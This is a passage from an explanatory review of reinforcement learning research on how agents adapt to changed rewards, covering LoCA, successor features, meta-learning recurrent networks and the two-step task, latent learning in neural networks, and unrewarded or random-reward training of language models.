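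Partial models also fit LoCA unusually well, because the environment has three levels of reward, the agent divides it by reward, and the change affects exactly one of the resulting parts. Alver and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on good early exploration and a suitable measure of similarity between states. It is much less obvious how to divide a game where hundreds of places give slightly different rewards. The local-forgetting buffer assumes less about where rewards lie, which may justify its slower recovery. Rahimi-Kalahroudi co-wrote all three papers from 2022 to 2024, and the papers share most of their tasks and settings, so their similar findings are weaker evidence than similar findings from three independent studies would have been.

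### Tests of world-model agents in 2025 and 2026

These results describe agents from 2019 to 2024. Literature searches found no LoCA experiment from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. Researchers still study how agents with learned models cope with change, but mostly by changing how the world works and letting the agent retrain in it. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten properties an agent needs to keep learning throughout its life, including a model of the world that it keeps revising. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent showed all ten, and they find that existing benchmarks each cover only some of them.

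A few recent experiments resemble LoCA in some respects. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) includes a grid in which stepping on lava at first loses the agent a point and ends the episode, but later becomes safe. This is a local change in reward, but the agent has to step on the lava to discover it and then relearns its route by using it. In *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026), a gate closes on the agent's usual path through a maze, which changes the links between places but not the rewards. An agent that could not update kept heading for the old route and failed. One that could update changed course only after the closed gate came into view, and one with full information abandoned the route almost at once.

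Old samples in the replay buffer are still a problem for DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers doubled gravity or halved motor strength partway through training a simulated walking robot. Agents that kept their full buffer never recovered, while agents that discarded old samples at the moment of the change recovered quickly. The experiment had only three runs per condition, and in this comparison the researchers knew when the change would come and triggered the discarding themselves.

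Discarding old samples hurts performance when the old conditions still hold or later return. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that favoured recent samples did better after a permanent weakening of the motors and worse when normal and weak motors alternated. When nothing changed, they reached a return of 735, compared with 936 for agents that kept all samples. Neither experiment confined the agent to one region after the change, so neither shows whether agents apply new information to places they have not revisited. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a DreamerV3 agent that needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from a simulated car to a real one, and about 10,000 to adapt to a single change in the real car. The paper leaves changes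 in reward to future work.

One result suggests that repairing the model may not be enough for agents like Dreamer. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) reports on agents that learned a series of tasks with replay and always ended up failing one of them. In three runs, the model distinguished rewarded from unrewarded moments in that task 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times as well as it had just after learning it. The policy network had lost the behaviour, although the model could still distinguish those moments. This was not a devaluation test, because no known outcome changed its value. But a Dreamer agent acts through its policy network, so correct predictions about T1 and T2 will not change where it goes until that network has also retrained on states outside the zone.

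## Successor features and recurrent agents under changed rewards

After a reward change, the agents in the LoCA experiments had to retrain a model, a set of values or a policy network before they could choose well. Two other designs need less retraining. An agent with successor features stores predictions about the future that it can combine with new rewards by multiplication. A recurrent agent holds recent rewards in its network's activity and adjusts to them without changing its weights. Neither plans through an explicit model of the environment, and both can still be influenced by the old reward, though in different ways.

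### Successor features

The successor table has an entry for every pair of states, which is unworkable when the agent sees images. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) replaced states with features. A list of numbers φ describes each step, for instance whether the agent picked up food or water, and a list of weights w gives the worth of each feature. The agent stores ψ, the discounted total of each feature it expects after taking action a in state s and then following its usual policy.

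r = φ · w

ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. If each feature marks a single state, ψ is a row of the successor table. The agent learns ψ by the same method as the successor table, and it learns w by fitting predicted rewards to observed ones.

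Outcome devaluation can be treated as a change in w, which is how Barreto and colleagues describe an animal whose desire for food and water shifts with hunger and thirst. Feeding a rat until it is full would lower the weight for food, and every stored value that depends on food would fall at once.

Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent of this kind from neural networks. One network turns the image into features, another predicts the discounted sum of future features for each action, and the weights w predict the reward. The feature network learns both to predict the current reward and to reconstruct the image. Reconstruction matters in a maze where only one square gives a reward, because features trained only to predict reward could be identical for all the other squares. The agent trains its reward weights and features separately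 from its successor predictions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) still describes this separation.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the effect of a distant reward change by training the agent in a grid maze, then raising the goal's reward from 1 to 3 without moving the goal. They let the agent update only the reward weights w, and its value estimate for the best first move from the starting corner quickly reached the new level. For a goal ten steps away, with their discount factor of 0.99, the correct increase would be about 1.8.

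The deep network thus handled a distant reward much as the successor table did in the six-state example. However, this tested only a value estimate. The maze had a single goal, so the best path stayed the same after the reward changed, and an agent that had missed the change would have taken it too.

### When the stored policy is the wrong one

The predictions in ψ assume that the agent keeps behaving as it did when it learned them. Suppose a start room has two doors. The left door leads to box L, which gives a reward of 5. The right door leads to a second room, where box R1 gives a reward of 3 and box R2 gives 0. With a discount factor of 1, the best policy is to go left from the start room and to open R1 if the agent is ever in the second room.

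The experimenter now raises R2's reward to 10, and the agent learns the new weight perfectly. The best plan is to go right and open R2. But the stored prediction for the right door is still one visit to R1 and none to R2, because the old policy chose R1 there. The agent values the right door at 3 and the left door at 5, so it goes left.

If the experimenter places the agent in the second room, it compares 3 with 10 and correctly opens R2. It would therefore pass a check on whether it had learned the outcome's new value, but fail the test at the first door. People had the same difficulty in one condition of the castle experiment. The agent has learned the new rewards, and its choice at the first door follows the old reward only because it still predicts that its later behaviour will follow the old reward.

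Generalised policy improvement, which Barreto and colleagues introduced along with successor features, partly solves this by storing several policies. The agent keeps a separate ψ for each policy it has learned. When the reward changes, it estimates the new w, multiplies every stored ψ by it, and takes the action with the highest value under any of the policies:

action in s = the a with the largest value of ψᵢ(s, a) · w, over all stored policies i

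If the agent in the example had once learned a task in which only R2 gave a reward, it would have a second set of predictions, in which the right door leads to R2.

| Predictions used | Value of left door | Value of right door |
|---|---|---|
| First policy, old rewards | 5 | 3 |
| First policy, R2 raised to 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Second policy, R2 raised to 10 | 5 | 10 |

The highest number after the change is 10, so the agent goes right. It makes the comparison again in every state, so it can follow one stored policy for part of a route and another for the rest, and can do better than any single stored policy. But if no stored policy ever went from the start to R2, the agent can't find a route there by comparing them.

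Barreto and colleagues prove that, with exact predictions, the rule does at least as well on the new task as the best stored policy. If each value can be wrong by up to ε, the shortfall is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). A second theorem gives an upper limit on the loss compared with the best possible policy, based on the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has a policy. That limit can be very loose. If LoCA had one feature for each goal, the weights would move from (4, 2) to (1, 2), a distance of 3. At a discount factor of 0.97, the limit would be 200, although the agent can earn at most 2 in the task.

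Such an agent should pass LoCA if it has also stored a policy for reaching T2 and if the new experience near T1 changes the weight for T1 but not the weight for T2. The weights would change this way if the two goals had separate features. But learned features may overlap, and updating w could then cause the same kind of forgetting that affected PlaNet and DreamerV2.

### Experiments with stored policies

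In their main experiment, Barreto and colleagues placed an agent in four connected rooms containing objects of three classes. The agent had to collect objects with positive values, avoid those with negative values, and reach a goal. Every 20,000 steps, the researchers drew new values between −1 and 1 for the three classes, for 250 tasks in a row. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a rival method that also reused old policies, and that method earned about twice as much as Q-learning. All the agents kept receiving rewards and learning throughout, so the experiment measured how fast they adapted over many changes, whereas a devaluation test would have measured their first choices after each change.

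A second experiment comes closer. An agent controlling a simulated two-joint arm had to reach one of twelve targets, but it trained on only four of them. The experimenters specified the current target by giving the agent w directly, which resembles instructed devaluation in people. As the agent trained on the four targets, it also improved on the other eight. However, its features were the distances to all twelve targets, so it had been learning to predict its distance from the other eight during training, and the new weights only had to select those predictions.

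Choosing features by hand like this would be hard in most environments. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) relaxes the requirement somewhat by extending the guarantees to tasks whose rewards are not exactly a weighted sum of the features. It also reports that the agent finds good policies on unseen tasks almost immediately.

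### Learning in the activity of a network

A recurrent network feeds its own activity back into itself at each step, so its output can depend on earlier inputs. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used such a network to build an agent that learns in two ways. A standard model-free algorithm slowly adjusts the weights over thousands of episodes, each with a new task from the same family. Within an episode, the agent learns through changes in the network's activity, which responds to its last action and last reward. The experimenters clear this activity between episodes.

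After the experimenters fix the trained network's weights, its recurrent activity still lets it learn. In each episode, the network chose between two slot machines with random, unknown payout rates and settled on the better one. It lost less reward than two standard algorithms for this problem, though more than the best known solution. When the experimenters removed the reward from its inputs, its choices fell to chance. The activity can also adapt much faster than the weights. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues, 2018) reports a later simulation of the same kind, in which the learning rate for the weights was 0.00005 and the trained network adjusted its choices at a rate orders of magnitude higher.

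### The two-step task

Wang and colleagues used the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and other neuroscientists introduced in 2011, to find out what kind of learner had emerged in the network. Each trial starts with a choice between actions A and B. In the network's version, A leads to state a on 80 per cent of trials and to state b on the rest, and B does the reverse. One state is more likely to give a reward than the other, and which one it is switches from time to time.

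Trials with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose the agent chooses A, makes the rare transition to b, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner credits A and repeats it. A planner raises its value estimate for b and, since B usually leads to b, switches to B.

| Last trial | Simple model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats | Repeats |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
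| Rare transition, reward | Repeats | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats |

In practice these patterns are only tendencies, so researchers measure how often the agent repeats its first choice after each type of trial. Wang and colleagues trained eight networks, fixed their weights, and found that they showed the planner's pattern. In one network examined more closely, the errors in its reward predictions also matched those of a model-based learner (r² = 0.89) and were unrelated to those of a model-free one. The model-free training algorithm seemed to have produced a model-based learner.

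The task differs greatly from the devaluation protocol. It has no separate phase in which an outcome changes value without the agent taking the action, and no extinction test, because rewards keep arriving and the agent keeps updating. The measure is a small shift in choice from one trial to the next. The task resembles devaluation in its rare trials, where the agent learns something about an outcome that should change how it values an action it did not take.

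### The same pattern without planning

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already shown by simulation that learners can produce this pattern without planning. They simplified the task much as Wang and colleagues later would, with common transitions on 80 per cent of trials and rewards on 80 per cent of visits to one state and 20 per cent of visits to the other.

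One problem is that a simple model-free learner can look like a planner in the statistics, even though it ignores transitions. When it has strong evidence for its preferred action, that action is usually the correct one. Correct choices are more likely to be followed by a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one, so these outcomes tend to occur when the learner would have repeated its choice anyway. Adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices removes the effect.

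That correction does not fix the second problem. A learner can use the place where it last got a reward as a cue for its next choice. It chooses A after a reward in a or no reward in b, and B after a reward in b or no reward in a. Akam and colleagues gave a model-free learner four situations, one for each combination of state and outcome on the last trial, and it acquired exactly these rules. The rules are habits that don't need to change even when a and b swap payoffs. Closer analysis distinguishes this learner from a planner, because only the last trial affects the learner's choice, whereas a planner's choice depends on several earlier trials, with gradually less influence from older ones.

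A more refined learner leaves no such trace. It assumes the world is always in one of two hidden conditions, "a is good" or "b is good", and updates the odds after every trial. If it starts at even odds and gets a reward in b, the probability that b is good rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80 per cent. A second reward in b raises it to about 94 per cent, ignoring the small chance that the payoffs have just swapped. The learner then follows a fixed rule, choosing B when b is probably good, without ever working out where B leads. Its choices still show the planner's pattern, including the slow decline over earlier trials, and it earned as much as the planner. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting both models to the full record of choices.

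Because the payoffs are equal, training for reward does not favour planning over tracking a hidden condition. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that their results were open to other readings. In 2018 they analysed the effect of earlier trials and argued that its slow decline ruled out an alternative model-free mechanism. The decline is evidence against the learner that uses the last reward as a cue, but the learner that tracks the hidden condition shows it too.

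Some direct evidence supports the hidden-condition account. Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on the task and compared their choices with several families of models. Planners and hidden-condition learners fitted best overall, but only the hidden-condition model matched the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial, and the match became closer with more training. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a conference abstract, but it fits what one would expect from the payoffs.

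Changing the transitions would distinguish the two accounts. If B starts to lead mostly to a, a planner that notices the change will reverse its choices, while an agent following the fixed rule "b is good, so choose B" will go to the wrong place. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* adds such reversals, which amount to transition revaluation, to the task for this reason. They are a weaker test of a network trained on thousands of reversals, since it could learn to track four hidden conditions instead of two.

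*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* used a version in which a signal announces each reversal. The agent had a default policy that training kept simple and a second policy that could depart from the default to reach its goals. According to *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, the second policy showed the planner's pattern and the default showed the model-free one. Pressure towards simplicity can thus produce something like a habit in an agent that also behaves flexibly. Even in this version, a network could learn one fixed set of rules for each signal.

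### Two-step scores and devaluation in people

If the two-step score measures the same thing as a devaluation test, people with high scores should also stop working for a devalued outcome. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) gave 90 people both tests online. Participants played two interleaved two-step games, one for gold coins and one for silver, and paid a cent for every choice. After 200 trials, the experimenters announced that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour were worthless. They hid all outcomes from then on and counted how often people still paid to play each game.

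This follows the animal protocol quite closely, including a check that the devaluation had worked. When participants had four seconds to grab coins freely from the screen, they took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones. Some people still paid to play for the worthless coins as often as for the valuable ones. Those with a stronger planning pattern in the two-step games adjusted more (p = 0.004), but the strength of the simple model-free pattern did not significantly predict how much people adjusted (p = 0.67).

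A participant could have passed that test by noticing the coloured border around the worthless game, without using anything learned about the choices inside it. A second experiment, with 95 new people, ruled this out by using a single game in which one second-step state paid gold and the other silver, so people had to change their first action. Again the planning score predicted who adjusted (p = 0.0002) and the model-free score did not (p = 0.70). Weak planning, rather than unusually strong model-free learning, seems to have set apart the people who kept choosing by the old value.

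These are correlations, though differences in how well people understood the instructions did not explain them. They are reasonable support for using the two-step task with people who have read how it works and played a couple of hundred trials. A recurrent network has had far more practice, and Akam and colleagues thought that long practice would allow an animal to replace planning with fixed rules. The correlation in people therefore doesn't establish that a network is sensitive to devaluation. The same caution applies to the language model GPT-3, which researchers later tested on the two-step task.

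### Familiar and unfamiliar changes

A learner that tracks hidden conditions would pass an ordinary reward revaluation test if the change is familiar from training. After observing that state b is no longer rewarded and state a is, it will choose action A at once, without retraining. In the 2016 version of the two-step task, the only thing that changed between episodes was which of the two states gave more reward, so the networks had practised this adjustment throughout training.

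Wang and colleagues found in their slot-machine experiments that such practice can also hurt performance. They trained some networks on pairs of machines whose payout rates always added up to 1, so a poor result from one machine suggested a higher payout rate on the other. These networks did better than networks trained on unrelated machines when tested on similar pairs, but worse when tested on unrelated machines. For example, if one machine pays out 60 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, a network trained on linked pairs may keep playing the first and never learn that the second pays more, because in its training the second would have paid out only 40 per cent of the time.

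The networks did cope with some novelty. Those trained on slot machines with clearly different payout rates also handled machines whose rates were closer together. In another task, each episode showed the network two new photographs, one that gave a reward and one that gave a penalty. After a single trial it always picked the rewarded one, even with photographs held back from training. In both cases the details were new, but the rewards changed in the same way as in training. The networks were small, with 48 units in the slot-machine and two-step experiments. Larger ones trained on more varied tasks might generalise further.

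A change in the size of the reward would be a harder test for a network trained on the two-step task. Suppose a gives a reward of 1 on 80 per cent of visits, as before, while b starts to give a reward of 5 on 20 per cent of visits. The average reward per visit is now 1.0 for b and 0.8 for a, so a planner that learns average rewards should come to prefer B. The hidden-condition learner of Akam and colleagues registers only whether a reward arrived, so it would still treat a as the good state and keep choosing A.

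## Latent learning of goals that were not rewarded in training

A recurrent network can adjust at once to a change in reward if it was trained on such changes. Heading for something that was never a goal in training is harder, even if the agent has passed it many times on the way to something else. Rats can do this. When hungry, they run to food that they ignored in a maze while full. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that neural networks mostly can't. On their account, training fits the weights to the current task, and the network can use other information it encountered only if a later task requires it in a similar way or cues it by association. They accept that networks generalise well in other ways, such as doing a familiar task on new inputs.

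Suppose a network trains on an input x with a task t and learns the correct output, f(x, t). The same input has a different correct output, f(x, t′), under another task t′. The claim is that training on t does not usually let the network produce f(x, t′) later, when it is no longer given x. This is supposed to hold even if the network has learned t′ on other inputs and could work out f(x, t′) when given x.

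Their example is a model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" and on the question of whom Plato taught. They predict how well it will answer that question and the reverse question, who taught Aristotle, with and without the sentence in its input.

| Question | Sentence in the input | Sentence only in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did Plato teach? (trained) | Correct | Correct |
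| Who taught Aristotle? (latent) | Correct | Wrong |

The three correct answers narrow down the reason for the wrong one. The model has stored the fact, since it answers the trained question from memory, and it can reverse a fact when the sentence is in context, but it cannot reverse the fact from memory. These comparisons serve as controls, like checking that a rat no longer wants the devalued food.

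### Objects that were never the goal

Lampinen and colleagues built a maze task modelled on the rat experiments. Each maze is a grid of rooms with nine floor squares each, doors in random places, and 20 objects scattered throughout the maze. The agent sees only the 5 by 5 squares around it, so from the middle of a room it sees just that room and its walls. A cue indicates which object the agent should find.

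In each maze, 15 of the 20 objects serve as goals during training. The other five vary from maze to maze, so an agent that has never had to find the red sphere in one maze will normally have had to find it in others. It will also have passed the sphere many times in that first maze. The task has two versions.

| | Reinforcement learning from pixels | Behavioural cloning from text |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 3,072, each with 7 by 7 rooms, some far more common than others | 100, each with 5 by 5 rooms, all equally common |
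| How the agent learns | By trial and error for reward | By copying the best routes |
| Goals per episode | Five in a row in the same maze | One |
| What the agent sees | An image | Characters for walls, objects and itself, after the maze's number and the goal |

Some agents also had what Lampinen and colleagues call oracle retrieval, in which the researchers choose past episodes to put into the agent's context. In both training and testing, they included at least one episode they knew was relevant, such as a trip through the same maze that passed the object. In the text version, the agent received only relevant episodes. In the pixel version, it also received unrelated ones, and the episodes were supplied as memory states saved when the agent first went through them.

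In both versions, agents without retrieval reached the five other objects far less often than objects that had been goals, which they could find even from new starting points. They still succeeded sometimes, because an agent that wanders will occasionally come across the object. Agents with retrieval reached the five objects significantly more often, but still much less often than they reached the trained goals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a long series of moves towards a new goal is harder to build from memory than a single fact. The pixel results come from only three runs and from the most common mazes, where the agents had the most chances to learn where things were.

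This tests latent learning rather than devaluation, because no outcome loses its value. The agent learns of the new goal from a cue, much as people do in instructed devaluation. It was never rewarded for this object, so a failure is not cached behaviour left over from an old reward. An agent that fails is more like one with successor features that has stored policies for 15 destinations but none for the sixteenth.

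### Codebooks and reversals

The text tests give clearer evidence of the failure, because a network cannot find the answer by wandering. One test used 4,096 codebooks, each assigning a code symbol to each of 40 input symbols. The network trained on the full definition of every codebook and on many examples of encoding. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in an encoding example. After training, the network could reproduce these definitions from memory, and it could encode the unused symbols when the definition was in its input. It got almost none of them right without the definition in its input.

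The reversal test gave the same result. The network trained on 20,000 made-up facts and on the reversed form of 19,800 of them. It still failed on the remaining 200 unless the original fact was in its input.

Oracle retrieval nearly solved both tests, but only if training also included documents in which the network had to use one part of the text to complete another, such as a definition followed by an encoding. Without such documents, the network had not learned to use the relevant text that retrieval supplied, and it scored about 6 per cent on the unused code symbols and about 12 per cent on the missing reversals. The pixel agents also needed such practice. When each episode had one goal instead of five, they had no practice at using what they had seen on one trip to plan the next, and retrieval no longer enabled them to reach the untrained objects.

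The text version of the maze is an exception. Retrieval helped there with one goal per episode and only 100 mazes, while the pixel agents failed with 100 mazes even with retrieval. Lampinen and colleagues do not settle on a reason. The text agents may have had an easier task because the researchers gave them only past trips that started at or near their current position, and an agent could follow such a trip until the object came into view.

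Two control experiments rule out simpler explanations for the benefit of retrieval. Training on much larger batches without retrieval did not help, and neither did retrieving irrelevant documents.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested when a network can infer missing facts from its weights alone. They trained networks on a made-up hierarchy of categories and their properties, with some facts left out. When similar things had similar properties, as when most birds have wings, the network could often guess a missing fact about one bird from the others. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed most of these hints. An earlier study seems to contradict their claim. Its model learned from separate documents that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin, and it then answered in German when asked to play Latent AI's assistant. They argue that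 association could explain this result too, and that success rates in such studies are usually low. This is plausible, but it makes their claim harder to refute, because almost any success could be attributed to some association.

### Why reconstruction did not help

Lampinen and colleagues designed the training to keep the agents from ignoring objects they didn't need. The pixel agents had an extra loss that made them reconstruct the images and text they received, and the text models had to predict whole sequences, including the parts that did not matter for the task.

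However, a network can reconstruct an image by carrying the details of its present view through its layers, without storing in its weights that the red sphere in this maze is two rooms north of the start. Even if it does store this, nothing in training links the location to the moves that would take the agent there. In the clearest case, the codebook network had stored every definition well enough to recite it, but it had learned to produce the code symbol after a marker that opens a definition, and encoding starts from a different marker.

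Reconstruction helped the deep successor agent of Kulkarni and colleagues, but that agent also had a fixed rule for turning its predictions into values. The networks of Lampinen and colleagues have no such rule, so they would have to learn one for each use of the stored information, and training covered only some of those uses.

### What the oracle leaves unproved

Oracle retrieval shows that the old episodes contain enough information and that the network can use it once it is in context, but not that an agent could find the right episode by itself. The codebook training set had 129 sequences for each of the 4,096 codebooks, more than half a million in all, while the retrieved sets in these experiments held three to seven episodes. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they sidestepped the problem of finding the right episodes. That problem may be worst for latent information, because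 a memory search based on similarity to the current goal would favour trips on which the red sphere was the goal, and there are no such trips in this maze.

The experiments also do not show whether the weights lack the information or hold it in a form that a single pass through the network cannot use. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) suggests that the second is true for some tasks. The paper used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, and the models became better at drawing conclusions from facts in their weights. They still could not recall a reversed fact directly, but they scored well above chance by proposing answers and checking them. To find who taught Aristotle, for example, a model could list several philosophers and check whom each of them taught, which is the direction it had learned. This brings stored facts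 into context without an oracle. It should work less well for a route through a maze, where there are many more candidates and each one is harder to check.

An agent can also prepare for other goals during training, for example by rehearsing routes to objects that might matter later. This avoids the search through memory, but someone has to guess which goals will matter.

### Random walks and shortest paths

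If weights mainly keep what the training task required, a network trained without a goal might learn a more general map than one trained to reach goals. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* by training GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, on sequences that describe movement through a 4 by 4 grid. Each square has a two-letter name, and each move is north, south, east or west.

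One model trained on random walks of 120 steps and learned to predict each next move and square. A second model saw a walk that visited all 16 squares exactly once, followed by a start and a goal, and learned to produce a shortest path between them. A third started as a copy of the second and trained further on the same task, but with random walks of 10 to 50 steps describing the grid. Every sequence had new names for the squares, so the models couldn't store a particular grid in their weights and had to learn to work out the layout from context.

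The random-walk model predicted valid next steps with 98.3 per cent accuracy on 5 by 5 grids, which were larger than any in its training. Its accuracy on 4 by 4 grids depended on how much of the walk it had seen. Accuracy was perfect after two or three steps, when the model tended to reverse the previous step, which is always a valid move. It fell to 71 per cent at around 11 steps and recovered to above 96 per cent beyond 30, by which time the tendency to reverse had almost gone.

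The first shortest-path model was perfect on its own task but failed on almost everything else. It scored 3.6 per cent on paths straight across a 5 by 5 grid, and zero when the walk describing the grid was not 16 steps long. The third model scored above 97 per cent for walks of 10 to 50 steps, but only 42.2 per cent on average on 5 by 5 grids and 17.4 per cent on 6 by 6 grids.

Baumgartner and colleagues then examined the networks' internal activity. In the random-walk model, a linear formula could estimate a square's coordinates from this activity, and by the eighth of the model's 12 layers it explained about 93 per cent of the variation in position. To test whether the model relied on this information about position, they erased the activity for all earlier direction words at the input to one layer at a time. The model then had to complete a loop by naming the square where the loop started.

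For loops of 4 to 12 moves, erasing the directions in the early layers reduced accuracy to almost zero. Erasing them from layer 8 onwards did not reduce accuracy, so by then the network had combined the moves into a record of position that no longer depended on the direction words. For a simple step there and back, this happened by layer 2. The shortest-path models depended on the direction words to some extent in every layer, and their accuracy recovered only gradually as the erasure started later. The third model depended on them in the same way as the second, although it handled far more kinds of walk.

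This is good evidence that the models work differently, but weaker evidence that exploration is the cause. The random-walk model was trained to predict every step of its sequences, while the other two were trained to predict only the path at the end, which averaged about four squares. The third model saw many random walks but was never trained to predict them, and it did not develop the self-sufficient map. The difference may therefore come from training on every step, whether or not the walk has a goal. Training a shortest-path model to predict its whole input as well would help separate these explanations. The erasure tests also used different tasks, loops for one kind of model and shortest paths for the others.

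The important test of latent learning would be to give the random-walk model a goal, as the CogEval planning tests do with larger language models. Baumgartner and colleagues do not report such a test. An older result suggests that the model might fail. In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024), transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2, were trained on random walks through rooms where different places could look the same. They predicted the next observation almost perfectly but failed badly at finding shortest paths. A modified network that had to compress its activity into a limited set of codes predicted just as well, and the researchers could build a map from those codes. An ordinary path-finding program then used the map to solve the problems almost every time.

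*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) makes a similar contrast with taxi routes in Manhattan. It used GPT-2 small for shortest paths but the much larger GPT-2 XL for random walks, so a difference between the models could be due to size as well as the routes.

### Training language models without reward

In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) claim to have found latent learning in language models. They trained some models first without rewards and then with them, and compared these with models that had rewards throughout.

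Their rewarded stage uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ. An answer's advantage determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely, and by how much.

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

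If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. In the unrewarded stage, the answers are not checked and each has an advantage of 1. Training therefore makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it has just written, with limits on how much one update can change it and how far it can move from its original version.

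The main tests were in mathematics, with six models from the Llama and Qwen families. The table shows average accuracy (in per cent) over six problem sets.

| Model | Before | Unrewarded only | Rewarded only | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
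| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Every model improved without rewards, and every two-stage model finished 0.4 to 3.1 points ahead of its rewarded-only counterpart. Xiong and colleagues also trained two models that operate computer and phone screens. The smaller one gained a lot from the unrewarded stage. On GUI-Odyssey, a set of phone tasks, it chose the right type of action 67.3 per cent of the time, up from 38.3 per cent, while a copy trained with rewards throughout reached 54.7 per cent. The larger one gained 2 points on the same measure but got slightly worse on several others.

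In some models, the gains made without reward are too large to be noise, but the evidence that two stages work better than one is much weaker. The mathematics table gives each model's best average score, so the researchers used the test results to choose which point in training to report. The paper lists 500 steps for both kinds of training without stating whether the totals matched, so the two-stage models may have trained for twice as long. Some of the tests are also very small, and the largest advantage, for Qwen 1.5B, comes mostly from three more correct answers on a 30-problem test and two more on a 40-problem test.

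Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that training without reward improves performance. The proof assumes that the current model already favours more useful words than the original model does. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the formula for the updated model gives back the original, with no gain. Later gains depend on the model having already drifted towards better answers, and the proof doesn't explain how that drift begins.

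The training formula also averages over the words of each answer, so a word in a short answer gets a stronger push than a word in a long one. If all answers have an advantage of 1, this favours shorter answers, whereas equal pushes on every word would cancel out on average in the first update. The averaging could help a model that tends to ramble or run out of space before it finishes, and recording answer lengths would show how much it matters.

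### Whether this is latent learning in Tolman's sense

Tolman's evidence was how quickly the rats improved once food appeared, and the equivalent for a language model would be faster learning in the rewarded stage. Xiong and colleagues compare best scores, but a model could reach a slightly higher final score while learning at the same speed or even more slowly. Much of the models' improvement also came before any reward, whereas Blodgett's rats improved little until there was food. Llama 8B, for example, went from 23.0 to 64.4 per cent on a test of school arithmetic before the rewarded stage.

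It is also unclear what the models could have learned in the unrewarded mathematics stage. A rat in a maze sees new corridors, but a model in this stage gets only questions and its own answers, with no sign of whether the answers are right. It can become more consistent or more likely to finish, but it receives no new facts that could become useful later.

Experiments with random rewards make this more ordinary explanation credible. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2, a model with published versions from many points in its training, using rewards that depended only on a coin toss. They prove that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. An early version of the model gained almost nothing on arithmetic problems. A version from the start of the last phase before post-training began at 13.5 per cent and gained 26.8 points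 on average over eight runs, four of which reached 59 to 77.5 per cent. The effect was erratic across twelve versions from that phase, with average changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random strings and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The model's accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. Because the training contained no problems to solve, the improvement is not evidence that the model learned maths from it. The model must already have had most of the skill, and training made it use the skill more often. Mao and colleagues think it may only have learned a better way of producing answers.

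Coin-toss rewards reinforce some answers and discourage others, whereas a constant advantage of 1 reinforces every answer. Neither depends on whether an answer is correct, but Xiong and colleagues did not test random rewards for comparison. Their models had also already been trained to follow instructions. Mao and colleagues avoided such models because earlier training signals would make the results harder to interpret.

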